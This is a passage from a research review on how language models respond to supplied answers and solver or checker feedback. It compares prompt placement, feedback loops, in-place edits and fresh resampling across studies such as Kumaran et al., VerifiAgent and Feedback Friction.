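A model that receives a supplied answer as feedback can see its own earlier answer, while a model that receives it in the prompt has not yet answered. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of seeing the earlier answer. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the exchange and added another language model's advice and that adviser's accuracy. Half of the conditions showed the model's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

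The researchers invented the adviser. They set its answer to agree with the model, disagree with it or be blank, and its stated accuracy to one of six values from 50% to 100%. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. Other models answered 500 questions per condition, except OpenAI's o1-preview, which answered 150.

Averaged over all the advice, Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see its first choice and 13.1% when it could. The gap was widest when the adviser disagreed:

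| Answers changed after opposing advice (%) | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice at all, so the researchers took its analysis no further.

The blank advice works as a repeat-question control, and it changes the picture for GPT-4o. With blank advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when the first one was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. Opposing advice therefore added 53 points with the answer hidden and 83 points with it visible. Seeing its own answer stopped GPT-4o from changing its mind at random, but hardly protected that answer from an adviser. Gemma 3 12B behaved differently. It never changed a visible answer after blank advice and changed roughly 12% of hidden ones, so opposing advice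 added about 39 points with the answer visible and 73 with it hidden. (Subtraction is only a rough correction here, since the answers that change at random are often the ones that advice would also have changed.)

Kumaran and colleagues call this attachment to a visible earlier answer a choice-supportive bias. It also appeared in the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of the two options and compared with the values given by Bayes' rule. After blank advice, which gave the model no new information, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first choice matched the Bayesian value almost exactly when the choice was hidden, but exceeded it by 21 points on average when the choice was visible.

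The experiment revealed a second error, in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser with 70% accuracy names the other. Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the rule required when the adviser disagreed. In this example, a drop of 17 points would become a drop of 43, leaving the model at 37% and changing its answer. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. When the adviser agreed, the ratios were only slightly above 1, at 1.10, 1.26 and 1.08. The models therefore overweighted disagreement much more than agreement.

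On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its answer should not change anyone's mind. Gemma 3 12B still switched to such an adviser's answer more often than not, unless its confidence in its own hidden answer was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the cut-offs were 92% and 96%, whereas Bayes' rule puts them at 60% and 70%.

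When the first answer is visible and the adviser disagrees, the two errors partly cancel. Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first choice was on average 9 points too high when that choice was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. Gemma 3 27B's was 1 point too high when the choice was visible and 34 points too low when it was hidden. GPT-4o's was still 25 points too low when its answer was visible. An average near zero can conceal errors in both directions, so it doesn't prove that the Gemma models weighed each piece of advice well.

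Kumaran and colleagues then tested three explanations for the choice-supportive bias in Gemma 3 12B:

- **Copying.** The model might repeat whatever answer it sees. On a task where it only had to pick the even number out of two, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers and 8.8% of its own, so it was not simply copying.
- **Preference for text in the prompt.** The model might trust written information over what it remembers from training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in writing. The bias remained, with 17.2% of visible answers changed and 33.2% of hidden ones.
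- **Loyalty to its own answer.** When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

The last test isolates the source label, because the answer and its position stayed the same. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could by itself lower trust in its answer.

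Newer models also tend to keep an answer that is already in the transcript. Huang and Zhang inserted prepared answers and measured how often models changed them without pushback, relative to the rate expected if the model answered afresh each time. Models changed bare answers at 53% of the expected rate and answers with written reasons at 37% to 40%. The written reasons made much less difference once a user objected. Averaged over nine models, they reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by 3 points compared with a bare answer.

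These results suggest that feedback placement makes a model less likely to adopt a solver's answer, though the reduction ranges from almost nothing to more than half. Whether that helps depends on the solver. Suppose a model accepted opposing answers, right or wrong, at Gemma 3 12B's rates of 85% with its own answer hidden and 39% with it visible. On the earlier 100 questions, where the model alone scored 60 and the solver's answers included 30 useful corrections and 10 harmful ones, the model would score 77 with its answer hidden and 68 with it visible. With 10 useful corrections and 30 harmful ones, the scores would be 43 and 52.

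This extrapolation goes beyond what Kumaran and colleagues measured. They chose advice that agreed or disagreed with the model, whether or not the advice was correct, so their change rates don't measure gains or losses in accuracy. They described the adviser as a language model, not a solver. In the hidden condition, they still told the model that it had already answered, which would not happen if the solver's output were in the original prompt.

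### One misleading clue under four labels

The source label can be decisive even when it introduces exactly the same words. Zhao and colleagues, in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, tested this with what they call the Prior-Authority Interaction Test. They began with questions that Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, had answered correctly and confidently before it used a tool and wrongly afterwards. Annotators condensed whatever had misled the model into a false clue of one or two sentences, pointing to a single wrong option. The researchers then switched the tools off and gave the model each question with the clue, changing only the introduction:

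- **Tool:** "An external tool now reports".
- **Context:** "Additional reference information".
- **Reflection:** "Your earlier reasoning may have overlooked the following clue".
- **Tool with warning:** the tool wording, plus a warning that tools can hallucinate or return incorrect numbers.

They also tested the clues on Qwen3.5-9B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. For each model, they counted only the questions it still answered correctly and confidently without a clue, so every change to the wrong option was a harmful flip.

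| Harmful flips (%) | Tool | Context | Reflection | Tool with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77.0 | 63.7 | 78.6 | 37.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 51.9 | 26.8 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5 | 41.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 49.8 | 44.1 | 69.2 | 19.1 |

On average, the models were most easily misled when the clue was presented as something their own reasoning had missed, but the order of the labels varied by model. Nemotron was most vulnerable to the tool label, while Qwen3.5-9B resisted that label better than context or reflection, even without the warning. Averages over three models are weak evidence of how a fourth would behave. But in all three, the warning reduced harmful flips, and the reflection label caused more of them than the context label did.

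Zhao and colleagues ran a control without the clue for Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 104 questions per condition. The reflection wording alone changed 9.8% of the answers, and the tool wording alone changed 2.0%. After these are subtracted, the clue accounts for 69 points under the reflection label and 75 under the tool label, which reverses their order. So part of the reflection label's apparent effect came from suggesting that the model had made a mistake, regardless of the clue.

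The four prompts differ in more than the source they give for a clue. "A tool reports this" identifies the source, whereas "your earlier reasoning may have overlooked this" hints that the answer is wrong. A rational model would take that hint into account if it were reliable.

The rates are also far higher than a designer should expect in normal use, because Zhao and colleagues selected 375 questions from a run of 18,448 and took each clue from a mistake that had already misled one of the three models. They focused on confident, correct answers because their threshold theorem implies that outside evidence helps least in those cases.

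The test's main limitation is that it contained no helpful clues, so it cannot show whether the warning improves accuracy overall. The warning lowered harmful flips under the tool label by about 31 points. If a solver offered 30 useful corrections and 10 harmful ones per 100 questions, that reduction would save about three answers. But if the warning also lowered acceptance of the useful corrections by 10 points, the three answers lost would cancel the benefit. A larger drop would make the model less accurate than it is with no warning.

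### A fresh solution or an edited one

A designer can have the model respond to feedback by solving the problem again or by editing its earlier solution. In the VerifiAgent experiment by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o did better when it solved the problem again if the feedback explained the error, but better when it edited its solution if the feedback gave only a verdict.

This comparison holds the content fixed and varies the instruction. It does not test prompt placement, since in both arms the model received feedback on an answer it had already given. But the advantage of a fresh solution fits with the choice-supportive bias, because a model that starts again is less tied to its old answer than one that edits it. The logic problems are the most relevant to solvers, because the checker used a symbolic solver on all of them. In mathematics it almost always used a Python interpreter, and for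 common-sense questions it used a search engine.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues raises doubts about how much the explanation contributed. They had GPT-4o answer repeatedly without feedback, stopping only when the checker approved an answer or after ten attempts.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no feedback | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.2 |
| New answers until the checker approves | 74.0 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
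| Fresh solution after verdict and reason | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| Fresh solution after verdict, reason and fix | 73.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 |

The results are almost the same, although repeated answering averaged only 1.3 to 1.6 attempts per question. The comparison is not exact, since repeated answering allowed more attempts on difficult questions. Still, a designer who has a checker could get most of the benefit by discarding rejected answers, without showing the model any feedback.

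### Editing the answer in place

Feedback can also replace the mistake instead of commenting on it. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) corrected the faulty sentence inside the model's earlier response, deleted the later text that depended on it and let the model continue from there. In the seating puzzle, if the model had written "Ann is to the right of Bob, so she sits in chair 2", the edit would change "right" to "left" and delete the conclusion about the chair.

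Choi and colleagues compared in-place feedback with ordinary feedback messages on five models and five benchmarks. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, made the edits. On four of the benchmarks it also wrote the feedback, and it could see the correct answer but was told not to reveal it. In-place feedback produced more accurate answers on every benchmark and with every model. It also beat a version of ordinary feedback that kept only the latest response and the three most recent messages, so a long conversation history was not the only problem.

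In the most informative comparison, the researchers made the same kind of edit but delivered the edited response as a new user message, with the old conversation still in view. These are the results after nine rounds on difficult mathematics problems (MATH-hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Accuracy (%) | Before feedback | Feedback as a message | Edited response as a message | Response edited in place |
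|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

The last two columns come closest to testing position, and editing in place scores 2 to 8 points higher in all four rows. On the science questions, however, most of the improvement came from the earlier step of replacing a description of the error with an edited response. For Gemma 3 4B, that step added 25 points, while moving the edit into place added less than 2, which is two questions out of 126. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the edited response produced no gain until it was in place.

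Even the last two columns differ in more than position. Editing in place removes the old mistake, which the message version leaves visible. Editing in place also changes the source label, because the correction looks like the model's own writing. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was biased towards keeping a visible answer only if that answer appeared to be its own, so in-place feedback may work partly because this bias then favours the correction.

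This could be dangerous with an unreliable solver, because a model might find it harder to reject a false statement in its own voice than one in a message from a tool. Choi and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong corrections. All the feedback in their experiment came from a source that had the right answer, although the automatic editor often applied it badly (only 40.6% of its edits to Gemma's mathematics were appropriate).

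For the fifth benchmark, ZebraLogic, the feedback came from a solver, Z3. Each puzzle is a grid of up to six houses and six attributes, and Z3 identified the cells that the model had filled incorrectly. The model received up to four corrections per round, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". In-place feedback again produced higher accuracy, even when the messages said only that the name was not Alice. With the full corrections, nine rounds of four can reveal all 36 cells of the largest grid, so the final scores largely measure whether a model can use and retain the corrections.

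An earlier version of the study looked at individual cells to find out where the gains came from. Compared with models given ordinary feedback, models given in-place feedback corrected more of the cells the solver had not mentioned, which suggests that they reasoned from each correction to other cells. But in the first few rounds, they accepted fewer of the explicit corrections and kept fewer of the cells that were already right.

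### The same solver output in both positions

Few studies, if any, have given a model the same solver output once with the question and once after its answer. The experiments with ZebraLogic and VerifiAgent used real solvers but provided their output only as feedback. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to varying the position but did not use a solver. None of these studies supports a general claim that solver output works better as feedback than in the prompt, or the reverse.

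Studies of systems that combine a language model with a solver usually test something other than how the solver's output is presented. He and Wang compared solving problems with and without a solver. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses solver feedback on Zebra puzzles, but only to repair the formalization. If the formulas have no solution, the language model has to loosen at least one constraint, and if they have several, it has to revise its reading of the clues. Once exactly one solution remains, the system returns it as the final answer. The language model never chooses between that solution and one of its own, so the system can't be used to test whether the model would choose better with the solver's answer in the prompt or as feedback.

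A direct test would give the same model the same questions and the same solver output, with the same source label, under four conditions:

| Condition | What the model sees before its final answer |
|---|---|
| Prompt placement | Question, solver output |
| Feedback placement | Question, own first answer, solver output |
| Hidden answer | Question, a note that it has already answered, solver output |
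| Repeat | Question, own first answer, a request to answer again |

Comparing feedback placement with the hidden answer would measure how much seeing its earlier answer makes the model keep it. Comparing the hidden answer with prompt placement would show whether a second round alone makes a difference, and the repeat would show how many answers change anyway. The solver's output would need to include errors at a known rate, and the questions would need to include some that the model already answers correctly. Otherwise the test would count wrong answers that become right but miss right answers that become wrong.

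The test would also need to be fairly large. If the two placements led to different results on 15% of questions, a test with 126 questions could not reliably detect a difference in accuracy below about 7 points. With 500 questions the limit would be about 3.5 points, and with 2,000 it would be under 2. Many of the differences between fresh and edited solutions in the VerifiAgent experiment are only 1 to 3 points.

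## Trials with feedback from sound checkers

In a feedback loop, a checker comments on each wrong answer, the model tries again, and the process ends once an answer is right. Retrying until the checker accepts an answer raises accuracy even if the model ignores the comments. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of solving any given puzzle. With 15 independent attempts and a checker to pick out a correct one, the model would solve 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% of puzzles. Comparing a feedback loop with a single attempt therefore can't show whether the model used the feedback.

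The loop also prevents the model from abandoning a right first answer, because a sound checker accepts that answer immediately and the model isn't asked again.

### Removing the feedback step by step

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 less and less feedback on 100 problems from each of four tasks. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with unfamiliar words for the actions and objects. An algebra program checked the Game of 24 answers, a short loop over the connections checked the colourings, and a plan validator called VAL checked the plans in both versions of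 Blocksworld.

GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts, and each new prompt contained all its earlier answers with the feedback on them. The feedback came in three levels:

- **Verdict:** the previous answer was wrong.
- **First error:** the first mistake in the answer, such as an expression that equals 12 instead of 24, or an impossible step in a plan.
- **All errors:** every mistake in the answer. (Game of 24 has no such level, because an expression has only one value to get wrong.)

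For the decisive comparison, Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback and the history. They gave GPT-4 the original question repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Accuracy (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
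| Checker, verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checker, no feedback, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Checker, no feedback, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Extra attempts helped little without a checker to choose among them, as the second row shows. With a checker, they produced most of the improvement on three of the four tasks, and any further gain from more detailed feedback was too small to detect reliably with 100 problems. Resampling also took less compute. A prompt that repeats the whole history gets longer with every attempt, so the total compute grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts.

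In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld trials, naming the first error raised accuracy by 27 points over a bare verdict and by 19 points over 15 attempts without feedback. These gains are too large to put down to chance, and they don't fit the researchers' conclusion that the level of feedback makes very little difference. One possible reason for the gains is that the model can start repairing a plan at its first impossible step, whereas changing the colour of one point in a network often creates a new clash elsewhere. But the feedback didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, where plans have the same structure, so GPT-4 may have needed familiar words to make use of it.

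### Calendar scheduling

Fuller feedback helped in a second trial by the same research group. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a set of checkers examines every proposal and returns objections to the model. In one task, GPT-4o-mini had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. Across 1,000 problems, up to ten rounds with full feedback raised its accuracy from 36.9% to 61.6%.

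When the feedback was only a verdict ("This time doesn't work") and a request for another schedule, accuracy was lower in every round. Naming only the first problem worked about as well as listing them all, as it had in Blocksworld.

This trial had no condition without feedback. It also ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so asking the same question again would usually have produced the same answer. The result shows that an explanation can work better than a verdict, but not whether either would work better than a series of varied fresh attempts.

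Two other experiments by Gundawar and colleagues suggest that the number of different proposals mattered more than the comments on them. When GPT-4o-mini proposed several meeting times per round, accuracy reached 87.4% after ten rounds, almost 26 percentage points higher than in the ordinary loop. When the prompt listed several earlier proposals that the checker had rejected, adding the reasons for rejection made no significant difference. This is plausible for this task because the list already shows which times to avoid.

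Some of a checker's findings can also reach the model through the statement of the problem instead of through feedback on its answer. In a travel-planning task with 180 requests, the researchers had the system remove from the next prompt's data any hotels the checker had ruled out, which makes it harder for the model to choose the same bad hotel twice. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 21.1% with ordinary feedback to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by less than one percentage point.

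### Real, wrong and missing error messages

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, October 2026) separated the feedback into its parts more thoroughly. The checker was Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose open model, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialized for proofs.

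For each difficult problem, they kept one of the model's failed proofs fixed and drew four new attempts under each of several prompts. They counted a problem as solved if Lean accepted at least one of the four. Some prompts contained an error message from a different problem, matched to the real message by type and approximate length.

| Added to the problem | Qwen: solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover: solved of 137 |
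|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction, notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the real error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with a wrong error message | 47 | 32 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and the real error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and a wrong error message | 27 | 12 |
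| The same, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Models solved fewer than half as many problems when shown their own failed proof as when given the instruction alone. A failed proof of another theorem did not cause such a drop, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain it. Qwen reproduced its own failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts when that proof was in the prompt, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt contained the other theorem's proof instead, the rates were 0.6% and 1.6%, respectively. This resembles the tendency to keep a visible earlier answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured, although Li and Li do not claim that copying caused the lower success rate.

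The content of the feedback mattered for Qwen. The real error message raised the count from 18 to 40, while a similar message from another problem raised it only to 27. But the real message only made up for the harm of showing the failed proof. No form of feedback reliably beat the plain instruction, and the highest count of all came with a wrong error message, presumably by chance.

The benefit was also narrow, coming mostly from 50 failed proofs that Qwen had written in an obsolete version of Lean. On those problems, the error message raised the count from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the gain was about 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from its error messages, perhaps because many of them reported only that a name was unknown, and the model didn't know the name that had replaced it in the Lean library.

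Li and Li then let the process run for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when its prompt included its recent failed proofs and their error messages, compared with 62.8% when it started afresh each time. Eleven problems are too few to establish that difference. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with the failed proofs and 75.3% without them, a statistically clear difference. The prompts with failed proofs were also about 9,000 tokens longer than the fresh ones.

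Two other 2026 studies found the same pattern in computer programming, where a set of tests takes the checker's place. Tests are weaker than a sound checker because a faulty program can pass them. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the tasks in one attempt. Showing it the failed program and the test results raised this to 68.8%, but starting afresh each time raised it to 74.9%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal, at 81.0% and 82.0%. Real test results were not detectably better than a notice that the program was wrong, whatever the size of the model.

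In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) did find a benefit from real test results. Three even smaller models retried problems that they had failed eight times, for a total of 290 model-problem pairs. They solved 8 with the failed program in view, 11 when they also saw generic remarks in the format of test results, and 26 when they also saw the real results. Fresh attempts also solved 26. As with Qwen's proofs, accurate feedback offset the harm from seeing the failed attempt but left the models no better off than if they had started again.

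### A sliding puzzle with a hint

These studies used small models or switched off the reasoning mode, and a stronger model might make better use of feedback. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that it can. The task was the 8-puzzle, which involves sliding eight numbered tiles into order on a 3-by-3 grid. A program ran the model's moves and stopped at the first illegal move or repeated position. The model then had up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position.

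The researchers compared three messages. "Repeat" presented that position as a new puzzle, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best scores with it. "Specific" feedback also stated what had gone wrong. "Suggestive" feedback added the smallest number of moves that would solve the puzzle from there, which a search program had calculated. GPT-5-Thinking reached its 68% with suggestive feedback and a prompt that contained worked examples of a simple search method, after solving 30% of the 50 puzzles on its first attempt. Its results with this prompt improved as the feedback became more informative, so the content of the feedback probably helped.

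The 38-point rise is also partly due to the three extra attempts and the saved progress. The checker keeps the valid part of a failed attempt, so "repeat" does not mean starting again. The most successful message went beyond commenting on a mistake by giving the length of the shortest solution, which is new information from a solver and indicates roughly how far the model has to search.

The same study tried giving models a program's output before each decision. The program listed all legal moves, the model chose one, and the program carried it out and returned the new position with a new list. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. This is only weak evidence against putting solver output in the prompt, because the model chose one move at a time and saw only its previous move, so it couldn't carry a plan from one step to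 the next.

### A correct answer with an ill-fitting explanation

A true explanation can do harm even when it comes with the correct answer. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in April 2026 on questions about ontologies, which are formal descriptions of categories and the relations between them. In a typical example, a VIP is a customer who has spent more than 1,000, and an "active VIP" is a VIP who is also an active customer. The ontology records that one active customer has spent 500, and that each customer has exactly one spending figure. The model must say whether this customer is an active VIP.

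The answer is no, because the ontology contains the customer's spending figure and rules out any other, so the customer can't be a VIP. GPT-5.4 often answered "unknown". That would be correct if the ontology contained no spending figure, since ontologies of this kind follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may still be true. To obtain the right answers, the researchers used a reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of an ontology. It added the claim and its opposite to the ontology in turn and checked which produced a contradiction.

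GPT-5.4 answered 180 such questions, with up to three follow-up messages in three of the four conditions.

| Follow-up message | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.9 |
| The answer is incorrect; reconsider | 81.7 |
| The reasoner's answer | 97.8 |
| The reasoner's answer and a hint about the open-world assumption | 67.2 |

The hint was a request to consider the open-world assumption, with the note that "missing triples are not negations" (a triple is a single statement in the ontology). Adding the hint lowered accuracy by 30.6 points and made the message less effective than a simple request to reconsider.

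Qi and colleagues call the better-performing version "verdict-only", but it told the model that the correct answer was "no" rather than "unknown". The request to reconsider was the message that gave only a verdict. The 30.6-point drop therefore measures the change when an explanation was added to a correct supplied answer. With the hint, GPT-5.4 still failed on 59 of the 180 questions. In 56 of those, it overruled the answer the message had attributed to the reasoner and ended on "unknown".

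According to Qi and colleagues, the hint was correct but addressed a different mistake. It was a warning against concluding "no" from missing information, but the "no" in these questions follows from information that is present. In some responses, GPT-5.4 reasoned correctly that the customer could not be a VIP and then answered "unknown" anyway. The researchers suggest that the hint triggered a general habit of caution, which the model followed instead of its own proof. They call this explanation plausible but unproven because they had no access to the model's internal workings.

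The experiment tested only one hint, on questions from a single template. It had no condition with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so it can't show that the mismatch caused the damage. Three other models rarely made the original mistake on a smaller set of questions. The 81.7% also needs some caution because there were only three possible answers, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would have found the right one within three follow-ups.

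### When the solver does not know the right answer

In all the loops so far, the checker could recognize a correct answer. In many practical systems it can't, because the model has to translate the problem for the solver. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) studies such a system. The model writes a program in answer set programming (ASP), a notation for rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless there is evidence that they are penguins". A solver called Clingo runs the program and returns its solutions or an error message. The model then either accepts the result or revises the program.

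Accuracy averaged 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them across five models and seven sets of problems. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 36.6% to 82.3%, while DeepSeek V3, a model without a reasoning mode, rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Newer models also need less help on some of these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 84% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without a solver, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

The revisions mainly repaired what the solver could detect. On three sets of puzzles, the four reasoning models made these errors:

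| Problem with the final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not run | 360 | 18 |
| Runs too long | 17 | 9 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Has a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

A wrong solution triggers no error message, so the model has to catch the mistake by comparing the solution with the question. Models varied widely in how well they did this. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3. The model can also rewrite a correct program and make it wrong. On one set of reasoning problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.5% without revisions to 93.8% with them.

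Ishay and Lee compared the revised programs with first attempts, not with repeated fresh attempts. Writing new programs until one ran would also have removed most of the 360 programs that didn't run, so their figures don't measure how much the error messages contributed.

Even when a model reasons correctly, an error in translating its reasoning for the solver can also lead to feedback that objects to a claim the model never made. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) describes a system that allows for this. A model chooses a move in a simple two-player game and explains its choice. A second model translates the explanation into logical queries, and a solver checks them against the rules of the game. If the explanation treats a payoff of 3 as higher than a payoff of 5, the query fails and the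 feedback corrects the comparison. The model is then asked to reconsider, but the prompt also allows it to reaffirm its original reasoning in case the translation was faulty.

The share of explanations without logical errors rose from 22% to 78% for GPT-4o, and from 19% to 37% for the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro. Three people judged the explanations, and an explanation counted as correct only if all three found no error.

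Their judgments also show how often a model should have reaffirmed its explanation. Of GPT-4o's 90 first explanations, 20 were correct and 70 were faulty. The system objected to 5 of the correct ones and 61 of the faulty ones, so 61 of its 66 objections (92%) were justified. The model should have reaffirmed its explanation in the other 5 cases, or about 1 in 13.

Mensfelt and colleagues do not report how often the models reaffirmed their reasoning, and they did not test a prompt without permission to do so. The permission also has limited effect, because the system translates and checks a reaffirmed explanation again. A model that correctly reaffirms its explanation may therefore receive the same mistaken objection until it reaches the limit of five attempts. Gemini 1.0 Pro reached that limit in 24 of 90 cases, and most of its final explanations in those cases were still wrong. It often repeated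 its earlier justification, but the errors were usually Gemini's rather than the translator's.

Even accurate feedback may push a model towards a particular decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its first answers and 23% of its final ones. The researchers counted either choice as reasonable. They note that a true statement about which option guarantees the higher payoff could bias the model towards it.

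### Measuring the message without the checker's choice

Comparing feedback with resampling under the same checker shows whether feedback helps more than another attempt. Because the checker picks out the successes in both conditions, this comparison can't isolate the effect of a single message on a single answer. *DeFAb* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would isolate this effect. Both groups get a first proposal and exactly one revision, with the same rule for selecting the final answer, but only one group receives the checker's account of what its proposal implies.

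*interwhen* (2026) tested how a checker's comments affect the answers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers cut off the model's saved reasoning where the checker had commented, then made the model choose one of four options, once with the comment and once without. The comment raised the probability of the right option by an average of 32.6 percentage points on maze problems and 7.9 on problems about the positions of objects on a map.

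Ruling out a wrong answer could account for part of such a rise. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to a wrong option and 10% to each of the other three, a message that rules out the wrong option raises the right one to about 33%, even if the model uses no other information about its mistake.

When no checker chooses the final answer, feedback can also increase the model's errors. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) tested a model on 32 tasks that ask whether a Java program has a certain property. The feedback was the raw output of JBMC, a formal checker for Java. Without this feedback, the model gave an average of 12.7 correct and 1 incorrect verdicts, and left the rest unresolved. With it, the model gave 22 correct and 7 incorrect verdicts, so the share of its verdicts that were wrong rose from 7% to 24%.

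Some counterexamples in JBMC's raw output can't be reproduced by running the program. In a preliminary test on 111 tasks, the researchers replayed each counterexample and set aside the 12 that failed. Every result that passed their checks was correct. The model received the output without the replay check, so it had no direct way to tell which counterexamples were spurious.

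## Correct help that models fail to use

A model can receive correct help and still give a wrong answer. This failure is hard to identify in an ordinary feedback loop, because the feedback may contain too little information to lead to the right answer. For example, a checker that reports only the first illegal step in a plan leaves the model to work out most of the solution itself. An experimenter needs feedback known to be good to test whether a model uses it.

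### Feedback from a writer who knows the answer

*Feedback Friction* comes close to this by giving the correct answer to the model that writes the feedback. One language model attempts a question. If it answers incorrectly, a second model receives the question, all earlier attempts, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full worked solution. The second model explains which steps were wrong or how to proceed, and a filter masks the final answer wherever the explanation reveals it. The first model then tries again with its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

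The questions covered competition mathematics (including AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems), trivia, school and university subjects, graduate-level science, and multiplying five-digit numbers. The answering models were three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking. A stronger model wrote the fullest feedback, working from a solution. For less complete feedback, the answering model either wrote its own from the same solution or received only a verdict. The Llama models became more accurate as the feedback became fuller.

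Even with near-perfect feedback, accuracy levelled off across models and tasks before reaching the nearly 100% that the researchers expected. The study's counts of shared failures imply that the three Llama models, on average, left about ten of the 30 AIME problems and about 55 of the 450 multiplications unsolved. The feedback clearly helped with the multiplications, since Llama 4 Scout began with only 2.2% of them right.

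The failures on multiple-choice questions are more surprising. GPQA, the science test, offers four options per question, so a model using only the verdict would be right by its fourth attempt if it never repeated a rejected answer. Yet for 29 GPQA questions, at least one of the Llama models never found the right answer. Unless its answer was unreadable, a model could fail such a question only by repeating an option it had already been told was wrong.

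The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved. Its labels matched human annotators' labels in 96% of a sample. Resistance to valid feedback accounted for all the failures on AIME, about 72% on trivia and 63% to 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. On GPQA, the share was 100% without extended thinking and 85.7% with it, but 85.7% could mean as few as six of seven failures.

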